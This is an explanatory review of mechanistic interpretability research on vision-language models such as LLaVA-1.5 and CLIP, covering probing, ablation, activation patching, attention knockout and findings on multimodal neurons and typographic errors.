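# Mechanistic interpretability of vision-language models: findings and limitations

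## What is a vision-language model, and what counts as explaining one from the inside?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Most VLMs take a picture and a question and write an answer; a smaller group only scores how well a picture matches a caption. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of such a network represent and which of them cause a given answer. Researchers developed most of the methods on text-only language models and then adapted them to images.

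When a VLM mentions a dog that is not in the photograph, the answer alone does not reveal whether the network failed to register the scene or registered it and guessed anyway, and the two faults need different fixes. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites hallucinated objects and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) as reasons to understand and control internal states. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a researcher's post from 2024, gives auditing and control as motives that older work on causal inference mostly lacked. The hope is to check a model for dangerous behaviour and to change that behaviour by acting on its internal states instead of retraining it.

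### One image and one question through LLaVA-1.5

Many of the experiments use one small open model, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It has three parts: an image encoder taken from an earlier model, CLIP; a language model, Vicuna, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters; and an adapter, a two-layer network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. In the 7-billion version, the language model contains more than 95% of all parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

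Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a street and asks, "What colour is the bus?" Software first crops the photograph to a square, scales it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It can use information from every patch to compute each vector, so the vector for a patch of sky may also contain information about the bus. The adapter then converts each vector to the length that the language model works with, and the resulting vectors are called visual tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter version, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the adapter converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120.

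Text reaches the language model in fewer steps than an image does. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The text and image vectors then form one sequence. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives the order for LLaVA as the system prompt, the visual tokens, and then the user's question. The language model then applies the same operations to every vector in the sequence.

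The language model in the 7-billion version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). After each layer it holds one vector for every position in the sequence, the hidden state, and each layer works by adding to what is already there:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and f is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the others and brings in a weighted mix of their content. The MLP transforms the content of each position separately. Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can delete or swap one and run the rest of the model unchanged.

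After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. If "red" has the highest probability, the model appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. Because the model computes this prediction from the final position, information about the colour must reach that position from the visual tokens, and only attention can move information between positions.

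Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. An attention head computes its weights as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), where Q and K are matrices computed from the hidden states, d is the length of their row vectors, and QKᵀ scores how relevant each position is to every other. M is the causal mask, which is zero for the allowed positions and minus infinity for later ones, so the softmax gives later positions a weight of exactly zero. Because the visual tokens come before the question, they cannot attend to it, and their hidden states are identical at every layer whether the user asks about the colour of the bus or the number of pedestrians.

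Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, list the directions in which information can still flow: from image to question, from image to answer and from question to answer. Selecting the bus as the thing to report on therefore has to happen at the question's positions or later. They add that the hidden states of the image and question stay fixed while the model writes, so each new word draws on the same states.

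LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two rounds. The first updates only the adapter, using 558,000 image-text pairs. The second updates both the adapter and the language model, using 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Neither round changes the encoder, so findings about this CLIP encoder on its own should also hold for the copy inside LLaVA-1.5.

The first round of training alone produces models that can describe images fairly well. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the adapters connecting three language models to three image encoders, which gave nine models. GPT-4o rated their captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained model of similar size. One puzzle that drew interpretability researchers to these models is why a network trained only on text can adapt to images so readily.

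### Other ways of joining images and text

CLIP is a contrastive model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and the vectors of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP does not generate text. People use it to search and classify images, and they use its encoders in models such as LLaVA.

Adapter models differ mainly in the adapter. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose adapter is a single matrix. InstructBLIP uses a Q-former, a small transformer that condenses the image into 32 visual tokens, so a token no longer corresponds to a patch. Its Q-former also receives the user's instruction, so the question can affect the visual tokens before they reach the language model. Some properties that LLaVA-1.5 has by design therefore don't hold for adapter models in general.

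Cross-attention models such as BLIP and Flamingo keep image vectors out of the text sequence and use dedicated attention layers to let each text position draw on them. Those layers are an obvious place to look for how the model combines image and text. In LLaVA, the same attention heads handle both image and text.

Some developers train one network on images and text from the start, rather than joining two finished ones. Interpretability researchers had reported little about this approach by early 2025. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, left out unified models, which both interpret and generate images, because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them. In an April 2025 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy cautioned that a result from one VLM may not transfer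 to the next because VLMs differ so much in encoder, adapter and training.

### Features, circuits and superposition

An explanation needs units, and single neurons were the obvious candidates. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Zhang and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, who gave the field much of its vocabulary, conceded in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a satisfactory definition was hard to find. They considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In practice, researchers mostly mean a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for one property,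 such as "red" or "dog".

That usage rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the hidden state contains the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, and any further features are added in the same way. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

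*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in certain additions along a spiral. The weak version has much support but is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues complain that a large share of papers assume it to justify linear tools.

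A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another. The larger LLaVA-1.5 has 5,120 dimensions, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that models of this kind contain hundreds of thousands of concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

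Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions for storing five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, because features were rarely active together and so seldom interfered with each other.

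It is harder to establish whether large vision models do the same. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports neurons in CLIP's image encoder that each represent several features, and links them to errors in matching objects with their attributes. But such neurons don't prove superposition, because perfectly perpendicular feature directions also produce them when rotated away from the neurons' axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

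A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. The components may be attention heads, MLP layers or features. Researchers make claims about what the model represents when they name features, and about how it computes something when they describe circuits.

### Present, readable, used

Three claims about a piece of visual information, such as the colour of a bus, are easy to confuse. The first is that the information is present in a hidden state, meaning that some function of that vector, however complicated, would recover it. The second is that people can read it with a particular tool. The third is that the model uses it, so that changing it changes the answer.

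A given tool can miss information that is present. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of the variance if the features are rarely active.

Lee and colleagues cite an example from a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes (small classifiers that take hidden states as input) to tell black pieces from white, and the probes were 62 to 75% accurate. Probes trained to tell "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. The hidden states did encode the board, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color.

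Krojer and colleagues compared three methods of describing a VLM's visual tokens in words, averaging the results over 15 models and all the layers they studied. The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state, made 24% of the tokens interpretable. Comparing the tokens with the model's input vectors for words made 32% interpretable. Their own method, which compares each token with hidden states that the language model produces for words in full sentences, made 68% interpretable. GPT-5 judged which tokens counted as interpretable, and its judgments agreed substantially, but not perfectly, with those of human annotators. A low score partly reflects the method used, and tokens that the best method cannot describe may still hold information.

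The most common mistake is to conclude that a model uses a property because a probe can read it from the model's hidden state. A probe detects a correlation, so the model may encode the property without ever using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* lists this first among the limitations of probing. The *Bridging* post gives the example of a feature in a small CLIP model that activates on pictures of pie. The feature might contribute to the classification "pie" or be a by-product with no effect, and researchers would have to switch it off to find out. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the hidden state to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe sits near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour, and even then the result covers only the inputs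 and the intervention that the experimenters tried.

The gap between the last two claims occurs in practice in VLMs. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) summarises work on "seeing but not believing", its discoverers' term for when a model registers the relevant visual cue internally but does not fully use it when answering.

### From BLIP to the reviews of 2025

According to Lin and colleagues, Cao and colleagues identified attention heads in image-and-text models in 2020 that specialise in interactions between images and text. "Multimodal neurons", which respond to the same concept in pictures and words, were discovered in 2021, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) counts that discovery among the early mechanistic work. In August 2023, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues) introduced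 the first tool for causal tracing in a VLM, adapting a method that others had used to locate factual knowledge in language models.

Palit and colleagues tested BLIP on questions about the colour of things, which it answered correctly about 80% of the time. They added noise to all 577 vectors of the encoded image so that the model no longer answered correctly. Then, in a form of activation patching, they restored single hidden states from an undisturbed run, one at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 200 examples, restoration helped almost exclusively in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder that writes the answer. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process image and text separately until the very end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still contribute weakly. Their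 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Two reviews of this work appeared in 2025. In February, Lin and colleagues concluded that methods from language models carry over with moderate adjustments, but that extracting circuits for particular tasks was still an open problem. In April, *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* found that most studies used models of 2 or 7 billion parameters. It also stated that sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features from a large learned set, "have not yet been applied to vision language models".

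That was already out of date when it appeared. In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B and changed the model's answers by turning up single features. *SAE-V* (2025) had followed in February. In August, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended the method to LLaVA-1.5, and by May 2026 *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had reused autoencoders trained on text to interpret visual tokens. Work on circuits took a little longer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) came out in February, a year after Lin and colleagues had listed the problem as open.

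## How are causal experiments run on images?

Before changing anything inside a model, researchers often check what its hidden states contain, and the standard tool is a probe. To test whether a layer encodes the colour of a bus, they run the model on many labelled photographs, save that layer's hidden states and train a small classifier to predict the colour from them. They then test the classifier on photographs it was not trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* explains that linear classifiers are preferred because a complicated probe might compute the colour itself, whereas the success of a simple one reflects how the model has organised the information.

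A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the next step is to change the hidden states and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Replacing tokens with an average

The simplest change is to delete something, which researchers call ablation. Neo and colleagues ablated visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 at the point where the tokens enter the language model. They replaced each token covering an object with the same vector, the average of the visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and left the other tokens alone. They used this average instead of zeros because visual tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, and they wanted a replacement of a kind the model normally receives. The match is only partial, because the average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than those vectors typically are.

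A VLM can also guess an object from its surroundings. To exclude such guesses, Neo and colleagues covered the object with noise in the photograph itself, and kept only photographs in which the model recognised the object without the noise but not with it. That left 4,318 images, each containing a small object.

Ablating the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had correctly mentioned it. Ablating the ring of neighbouring tokens as well, 33.4 tokens in total, raised this to 72%. Ablating 40 random tokens removed the object from only 2%, so the effect depended on which tokens were ablated as well as how many. Ablating the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method rated most important removed it from 49%.

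Mean ablation removes all the information in a token, so a wrong answer does not show whether the model needed the object's colour, shape or position. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend instead swapping in states from a second input, chosen so that the experimenter can vary one property and hold the others fixed.

### Activation patching in both directions

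Take a photograph of a red bus and a copy in which the bus is blue, with the same question about its colour. These form a counterfactual pair: two inputs that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the blue bus and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the red bus and record the probability of "blue".
3. Run it on the red bus again, but at one layer and position overwrite the hidden state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
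4. Record how far the answer has moved towards "blue", then repeat for other layers and positions.

Many experiments pair a clean input, which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted one. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the correct answer. Copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the states they replace were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If one attention head finds the bus, another reads its colour, and the answer requires both, then disrupting either head breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it because the other is still corrupted. If two heads each deliver the colour independently, restoring either is enough, and disrupting only one does not change the answer. Language models contain such backups, and in one study that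 Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. With the red and blue buses, it can find components that handle the colour, but it will miss those that recognise a bus or represent that the answer should be a colour, because they behave the same way in both runs.

To compare patches, researchers need a common scale. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, use a restoration score:

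restoration score = [P(new answer after patching) − P(new answer originally)] / [P(new answer on the counterfactual input) − P(new answer originally)]

For example, if "blue" has a probability of 0.05 on the red bus, 0.85 on the blue bus and 0.65 on the red bus after patching, the score is (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.75. The patch moved the model three quarters of the way to the other answer. The ratio can take extreme values when the denominator is very small, so Salazar and colleagues clip it to between 0 and 1. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio to the match between an image and a caption, and notes that a patch can also overshoot and score above 1.

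A score can be low even when the information is present. In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and inserted the hidden states of the question's tokens from a run with the real image. For questions about a shape's position, the score was only 0.08. Yet the correct answer always ranked highest among the four permitted ones (top, bottom, left and right). In 399 of 400 cases, the model ranked "center", which was not on the list, even higher.

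*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring the logit difference instead of the probability. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a rival, so it cancels the effect of a component that raises every colour word equally. It also reveals components that work against the correct answer, which probabilities can hide. If corruption has already reduced the correct answer's probability to 0.03, such a component can lower it by at most 0.03 more.

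### Attention knockout

A knockout leaves the hidden states alone and cuts a connection between positions. It uses the mask M that already stops tokens from attending to later ones. To prevent position r from reading position c, the experimenter changes one entry:

M̂(r, c) = M(r, c) − ∞ for each blocked pair, and M̂(r, c) = M(r, c) otherwise

The blocked position then gets no weight, just as later positions do, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. A knockout therefore also increases the weight on every position that r can still attend to.

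Experimenters usually block all attention heads across several layers, because information stopped at one layer could cross at the next. Neo and colleagues blocked the final position in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to an object's tokens and their neighbours, using 100 questions about objects. Blocking layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the original performance, and blocking all layers left 67%. Reading the object's tokens directly evidently helps, but the model can often answer correctly without doing so. Salazar and colleagues caution that such knockouts test whether a model can do without a connection, not whether it normally uses it, because the model may fall back on another route when one is blocked.

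### Estimating thousands of patches with gradients

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* points out that each patch requires another full run of the model. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, patching each of 576 visual tokens at each of 32 layers would take 18,432 runs for a single pair of images. Patching individual heads or neurons would take additional runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used a version with integrated gradients to compare how three VLMs handle the same tasks in images and in text. For a component u with activation a(u) on the original prompt and a′(u) on the counterfactual one, they compute

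E(u) = | (a′(u) − a(u)) × (1/k) Σᵢ ∂LD/∂a(u) |, for i = 1 to k

where LD is the logit difference between the two answers. The gradient gives the change in LD per small change in the activation. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations estimates what a real patch would do. This works exactly only if LD responds in a straight line, and a slope measured at one point can mislead badly where the response levels off. Nikankin and colleagues therefore average the slope over k = 5 inputs that blend the two prompts' input vectors in different proportions.

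The amount of computation no longer grows with the number of components, but the result is still an estimate. The blended inputs don't correspond to any real picture, and taking the absolute value removes information about whether a component helps or hurts. The method is best for shortlisting components, and Nikankin and colleagues tested their shortlist by ablating everything not on it.

### What breaks when the input is a picture

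These methods need a suitable second input, which is easy to find for text. An experimenter can change "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", choosing names with the same number of tokens so that every other word keeps its position. Nikankin and colleagues discarded prompts that did not fit such a template.

An image patch has no such substitute, because a single patch of red paint doesn't identify an object. The bus covers many patches, and the image encoder may have spread information about it to patches outside the bus. A photograph of a different vehicle will show it at another size and in another place, so copying hidden states position by position could replace the state for a patch of sky with the state for a wheel.

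Adding noise seems to avoid the problem, since the picture stays the same and every position lines up. Palit and colleagues used noise in 2023 to apply causal tracing to BLIP. For each image, they drew noise from a normal distribution centred on 1 and multiplied all the patch vectors by it. They tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5 by inspecting a curve, reasoning that too little noise would make restoration trivial and too much would make it impossible. With this noise level, they found that restoration helped almost exclusively in BLIP's last layers. The average restoration score was negative at a few of the settings they tried, and they left the role of the noise level as an open question.

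A month later, Zhang and Nanda published evidence from language models that noise can disrupt a model's processing as well as remove information. In their task, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the name gave the right one an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, the heads kept this pattern with the roles reversed. Under Gaussian noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped sentences but only about half of it in the noisy ones, apparently because the noise had disturbed the mechanism that would have used the restored information.

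Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and said they were not claiming that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a more sharply localised result than adding noise did. Later papers on VLMs sometimes cite them for a stronger conclusion.

The effect of the type of corruption in a VLM seems to depend on the task. Salazar and colleagues repeated their noise-image experiment on photographs, using plain black and plain white images in place of noise. The model named the correct object in 82% of cases with noise and 92% with either plain image, while its accuracy on spatial relations stayed at about 95% with all three. Researchers still use noise because it works on any photograph and needs no partner image. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the input image and then traces seven categories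 of token, including the visual tokens of the object and the words that name it.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one respect

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) set out to create an image equivalent of the word swap. Their pipeline, NOTICE, uses semantic image pairs, photographs whose labels differ in one element. They pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, a modern building with an ancient one, and a happy face with an angry one. The question offers both answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

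The photographs in a pair show different scenes, so their visual tokens do not correspond by position. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead patched text positions, which match because the question is the same in both runs. In BLIP they patched at the word for the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5 they studied the heads mainly at the closing marker "Assistant:", where single heads shifted the logit difference by up to 0.4, compared with at most 0.016 at the answer word. These experiments show where information from the image acts once it has reached the text, but not how the visual tokens store it.

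On BLIP, semantic pairs produced large effects in the middle MLP layers, whereas noise again produced them only at the end of the network. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the semantic pairs more reliable, partly because earlier studies had found the middle layers important in language models. That is weak support, because such experiments are partly meant to test whether BLIP works like a language model. The comparison still shows that the 2023 findings on BLIP depend on how the experimenter corrupts the image.

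They then looked for "universal" heads, whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in all three datasets. BLIP had three:

- Head 0 in layer 3 attends to the patches showing the object that a word names. On faces, it links the word for an emotion to the mouth. Golovanevsky and colleagues call this object detection.
- Head 3 in layer 5 attends away from the named object (object suppression), except on faces, where it behaves like the next head.
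- Head 11 in layer 0 attends away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract very high attention, and spreads its attention over the rest (outlier suppression).

In LLaVA-1.5, they found six or seven heads that mattered for both image and text corruption (their two counts differ), and all of these mainly performed outlier suppression. They conclude that cross-attention heads tie words to regions of the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but they named the heads' functions by looking at attention maps, which they concede may not be faithful explanations. The conclusion about LLaVA also covers only the text positions they patched. They used only questions that BLIP answered correctly, and BLIP scored 16.1% on the puppy-and-goat dataset under a strict marking scheme, so the results for that dataset describe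 a minority of cases.

Editing a photograph keeps more of the scene fixed. Golovanevsky and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint parts of pictures, for instance moving a seated man from sand to a chair. The patching results closely resembled those from natural pairs. However, the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers, and a model might react to those rather than to the intended edit. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, attributes and relations separately, so experimenters can compare the components that respond to each.

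Salazar and colleagues avoided the need for an image generator by flipping photographs horizontally, which swaps left and right but leaves the scene equally hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered more than 90% of the questions in each of the seven resulting datasets. However, flipping only helps with questions about left and right. Because it moves everything in the picture, it suits experiments that patch all visual tokens together, but not those that patch a single token.

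Drawings give the strictest control over what changes between images. Salazar and colleagues placed coloured shapes on a white three-by-three grid and changed only the shape, only its position, or only its relation to a second shape. Drawings are less realistic than photographs, however, and this can affect the conclusion. In the group's experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B handled questions about location differently on drawings and on photographs.

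Experiments can also keep the image fixed and change the instruction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows a model an object in an unusual colour and asks it to answer either from the image or from general knowledge, then patches the final position between the two runs in both directions. This isolates whatever selects the source of the answer. When the instruction comes after the image, the method cannot locate the colour in the visual tokens, because their hidden states are identical in both runs.

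### Patching all visual tokens or only a few

Replacing every visual token avoids having to decide which ones belong to the object. Before the first layer of a model like LLaVA-1.5, however, this is the same as showing the model the other picture, so the restoration score is always 1. At later layers, the score can fall only to the extent that other positions have already received the relevant information from the image, so the informative result is the layer at which it falls.

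*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched hidden states in nine VLMs between runs on an object in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a yellow and a blue banana. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the same effect as patching the whole sequence, while patching only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of answers. Patching only the last token, the usual choice in language models, also changed few answers. The paper concludes that the text tokens carry no causal information about whether the model follows the image. However, because the two runs differ only in the picture, the text tokens' hidden states can't differ until they have received information from the image tokens. The result therefore holds only for the layer that was patched, and it doesn't identify which image tokens mattered.

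Patching a few tokens is more specific but harder to interpret, because a token can carry information about more than its own patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects, using one image with objects A and B and another with only A. Copying B's token into the image with only A raised the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, even though A appeared in both images. By then, A's token evidently carried information about the whole scene.

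Most of these experiments also patch one component or one group of tokens at a time. Adding up the results assumes that each effect stays the same when another part of the model changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches generally cannot test this assumption. It can be tested by changing an earlier component and then measuring the later one's effect again. When the paper did this for two connected types of head in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This supports the assumption for one well-studied circuit in a language model, but backup heads show that other components can respond much more strongly when an earlier component changes.

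## What has been found inside the image encoder?

If the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 drops or distorts a detail in a picture, the language model has no other source for it. Researchers began studying CLIP's internals in 2021, within months of its release and two years before LLaVA.

### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in a CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer in LLaVA. They searched a dataset for the images that activated each neuron most and used gradients to generate images that activated it strongly. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or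 drawn.

Most neurons in this model were easy to interpret, but some knowledge had no dedicated neuron. The model could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated structure, held the information.

Multimodal neurons may explain typographic errors, in which CLIP classifies an object by the text written on it. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod because a handwritten note on it reads "iPod". In a similar error, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the picture. OpenAI links this error to a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, later layers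 that rely on that neuron cannot distinguish the two. But the dollar signs also change the activity of other neurons, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the piggy bank neuron.

Later work traced the errors to particular attention heads in vision transformers, the kind of encoder LLaVA uses. A vision transformer holds one vector for each image patch, plus an extra one called the class token. The class token gathers information from the patches through attention, and CLIP uses its final state to represent the whole image. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) pasted misleading words onto photographs and trained probes to predict either the object or the word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for words stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%.

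A few heads in the second half of the encoder gave an unusually large share of their attention to patches with text. Hufe and colleagues deleted what these heads, at most a tenth of the total, add to the class token. Across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy on the altered photographs rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on the originals changed by less than one point. Hufe and colleagues had chosen the heads partly by their effect on such altered photographs, but accuracy also rose by 12 to 17 points on a separate set of real objects with written labels.

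Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without using class labels. They broke down each late head's output with a sparse transcoder, a network that predicts a component's output from a few active features. In some heads, most features responded to images that had only lettering in common, while in others most responded to images of similar things. Cutting the first group of heads off from the image patches raised average accuracy on the same set of labelled objects from 55% to about 70%. Many heads fell between the two groups, and the researchers left them unclassified.

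This repair may do less for a VLM because it protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues point out that models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, so the word written in the image can still reach the language model through them.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector into labelled parts

The heads above came from a search for one kind of behaviour. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, set out to describe what every important head contributes. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to what is already there, so CLIP's final image vector is a sum:

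M(I) = P z(0) + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ c(i, l, h) + Σₗ P m(l)

c(i, l, h) = P α(i, l, h) W(l, h) z(i, l−1)

Here z(0) is the class token's starting vector, m(l) is what the MLP in layer l adds to the class token, and P is a matrix that maps vectors into CLIP's shared space for images and text. The term c(i, l, h) is what head h in layer l adds to the class token from position i. It depends on the attention weight α from the class token to that position, the hidden state z(i, l−1) there, and the head's matrix W. The formula omits a normalisation step, which rescales the terms.

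Summing c over all positions gives one head's contribution, and summing it over all heads and layers gives one patch's contribution. Both are vectors in the shared space, so researchers can compare them directly with CLIP's vector for any text.

These are only direct contributions. A layer can also matter indirectly, by changing what later layers do, and the formula does not separate out that effect. To find the layers with large direct contributions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced layers' contributions with their averages over many images. Doing this for all the MLPs lowered a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect.

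They then labelled the 64 heads in those four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images, and compute CLIP's text vectors for a list of 3,498 descriptions.
2. For each description, take the dot product of its vector with every recorded contribution. Choose the description for which this number varies most between images.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice explains something new.
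4. Repeat until the head has the desired number of descriptions.

The descriptions listed for some heads have an obvious theme. One head's top descriptions include "Image with a red color" and "Sepia-toned photograph". Another head's include places such as a subway station and a home interior, and a third head's include countries and cities. A head labelled "counting" has "Image with six subjects" at the top of its list, but also "An image of the number 3", so it may mix quantities with written numerals. Another head is for letters, which fits the work on typographic errors.

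To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that lay along the directions of its 60 chosen descriptions and averaged out everything else. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model, and was higher than with the same number of random directions. Together, the chosen directions therefore preserve most of what the model needs to classify images, but this doesn't show that each description is right.

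TextSpan can only label a head with descriptions from a fixed list. Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the list, and asked it for more descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours. A head that responds to a property missing from the list gets the closest available description or a mix of unrelated ones. Many heads had no clear theme. The researchers suggest that some of these may respond to properties missing from the list, while others may have no single role or may make sense only in combination with other heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* raises the same concern about methods that depend on labelled examples of concepts.

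Removing heads tests their labels more strongly than reading the labels does. The Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a bird whose background does not match. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads whose descriptions concerned location and replaced their contributions with averages. In the large model, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they ran five trials that each removed ten random heads, and the best reached 57.7%. Removing the location heads therefore gained about 15 points more than the best random trial. In the largest model, removing location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

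The MLPs have a small direct effect on the image vector, but their neurons can also affect it indirectly, through later attention heads. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, examined these indirect effects. The neurons with large indirect effects were in fairly late layers, and each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A neuron's effects on different images lay approximately along one direction, which makes it possible to describe that direction in words.

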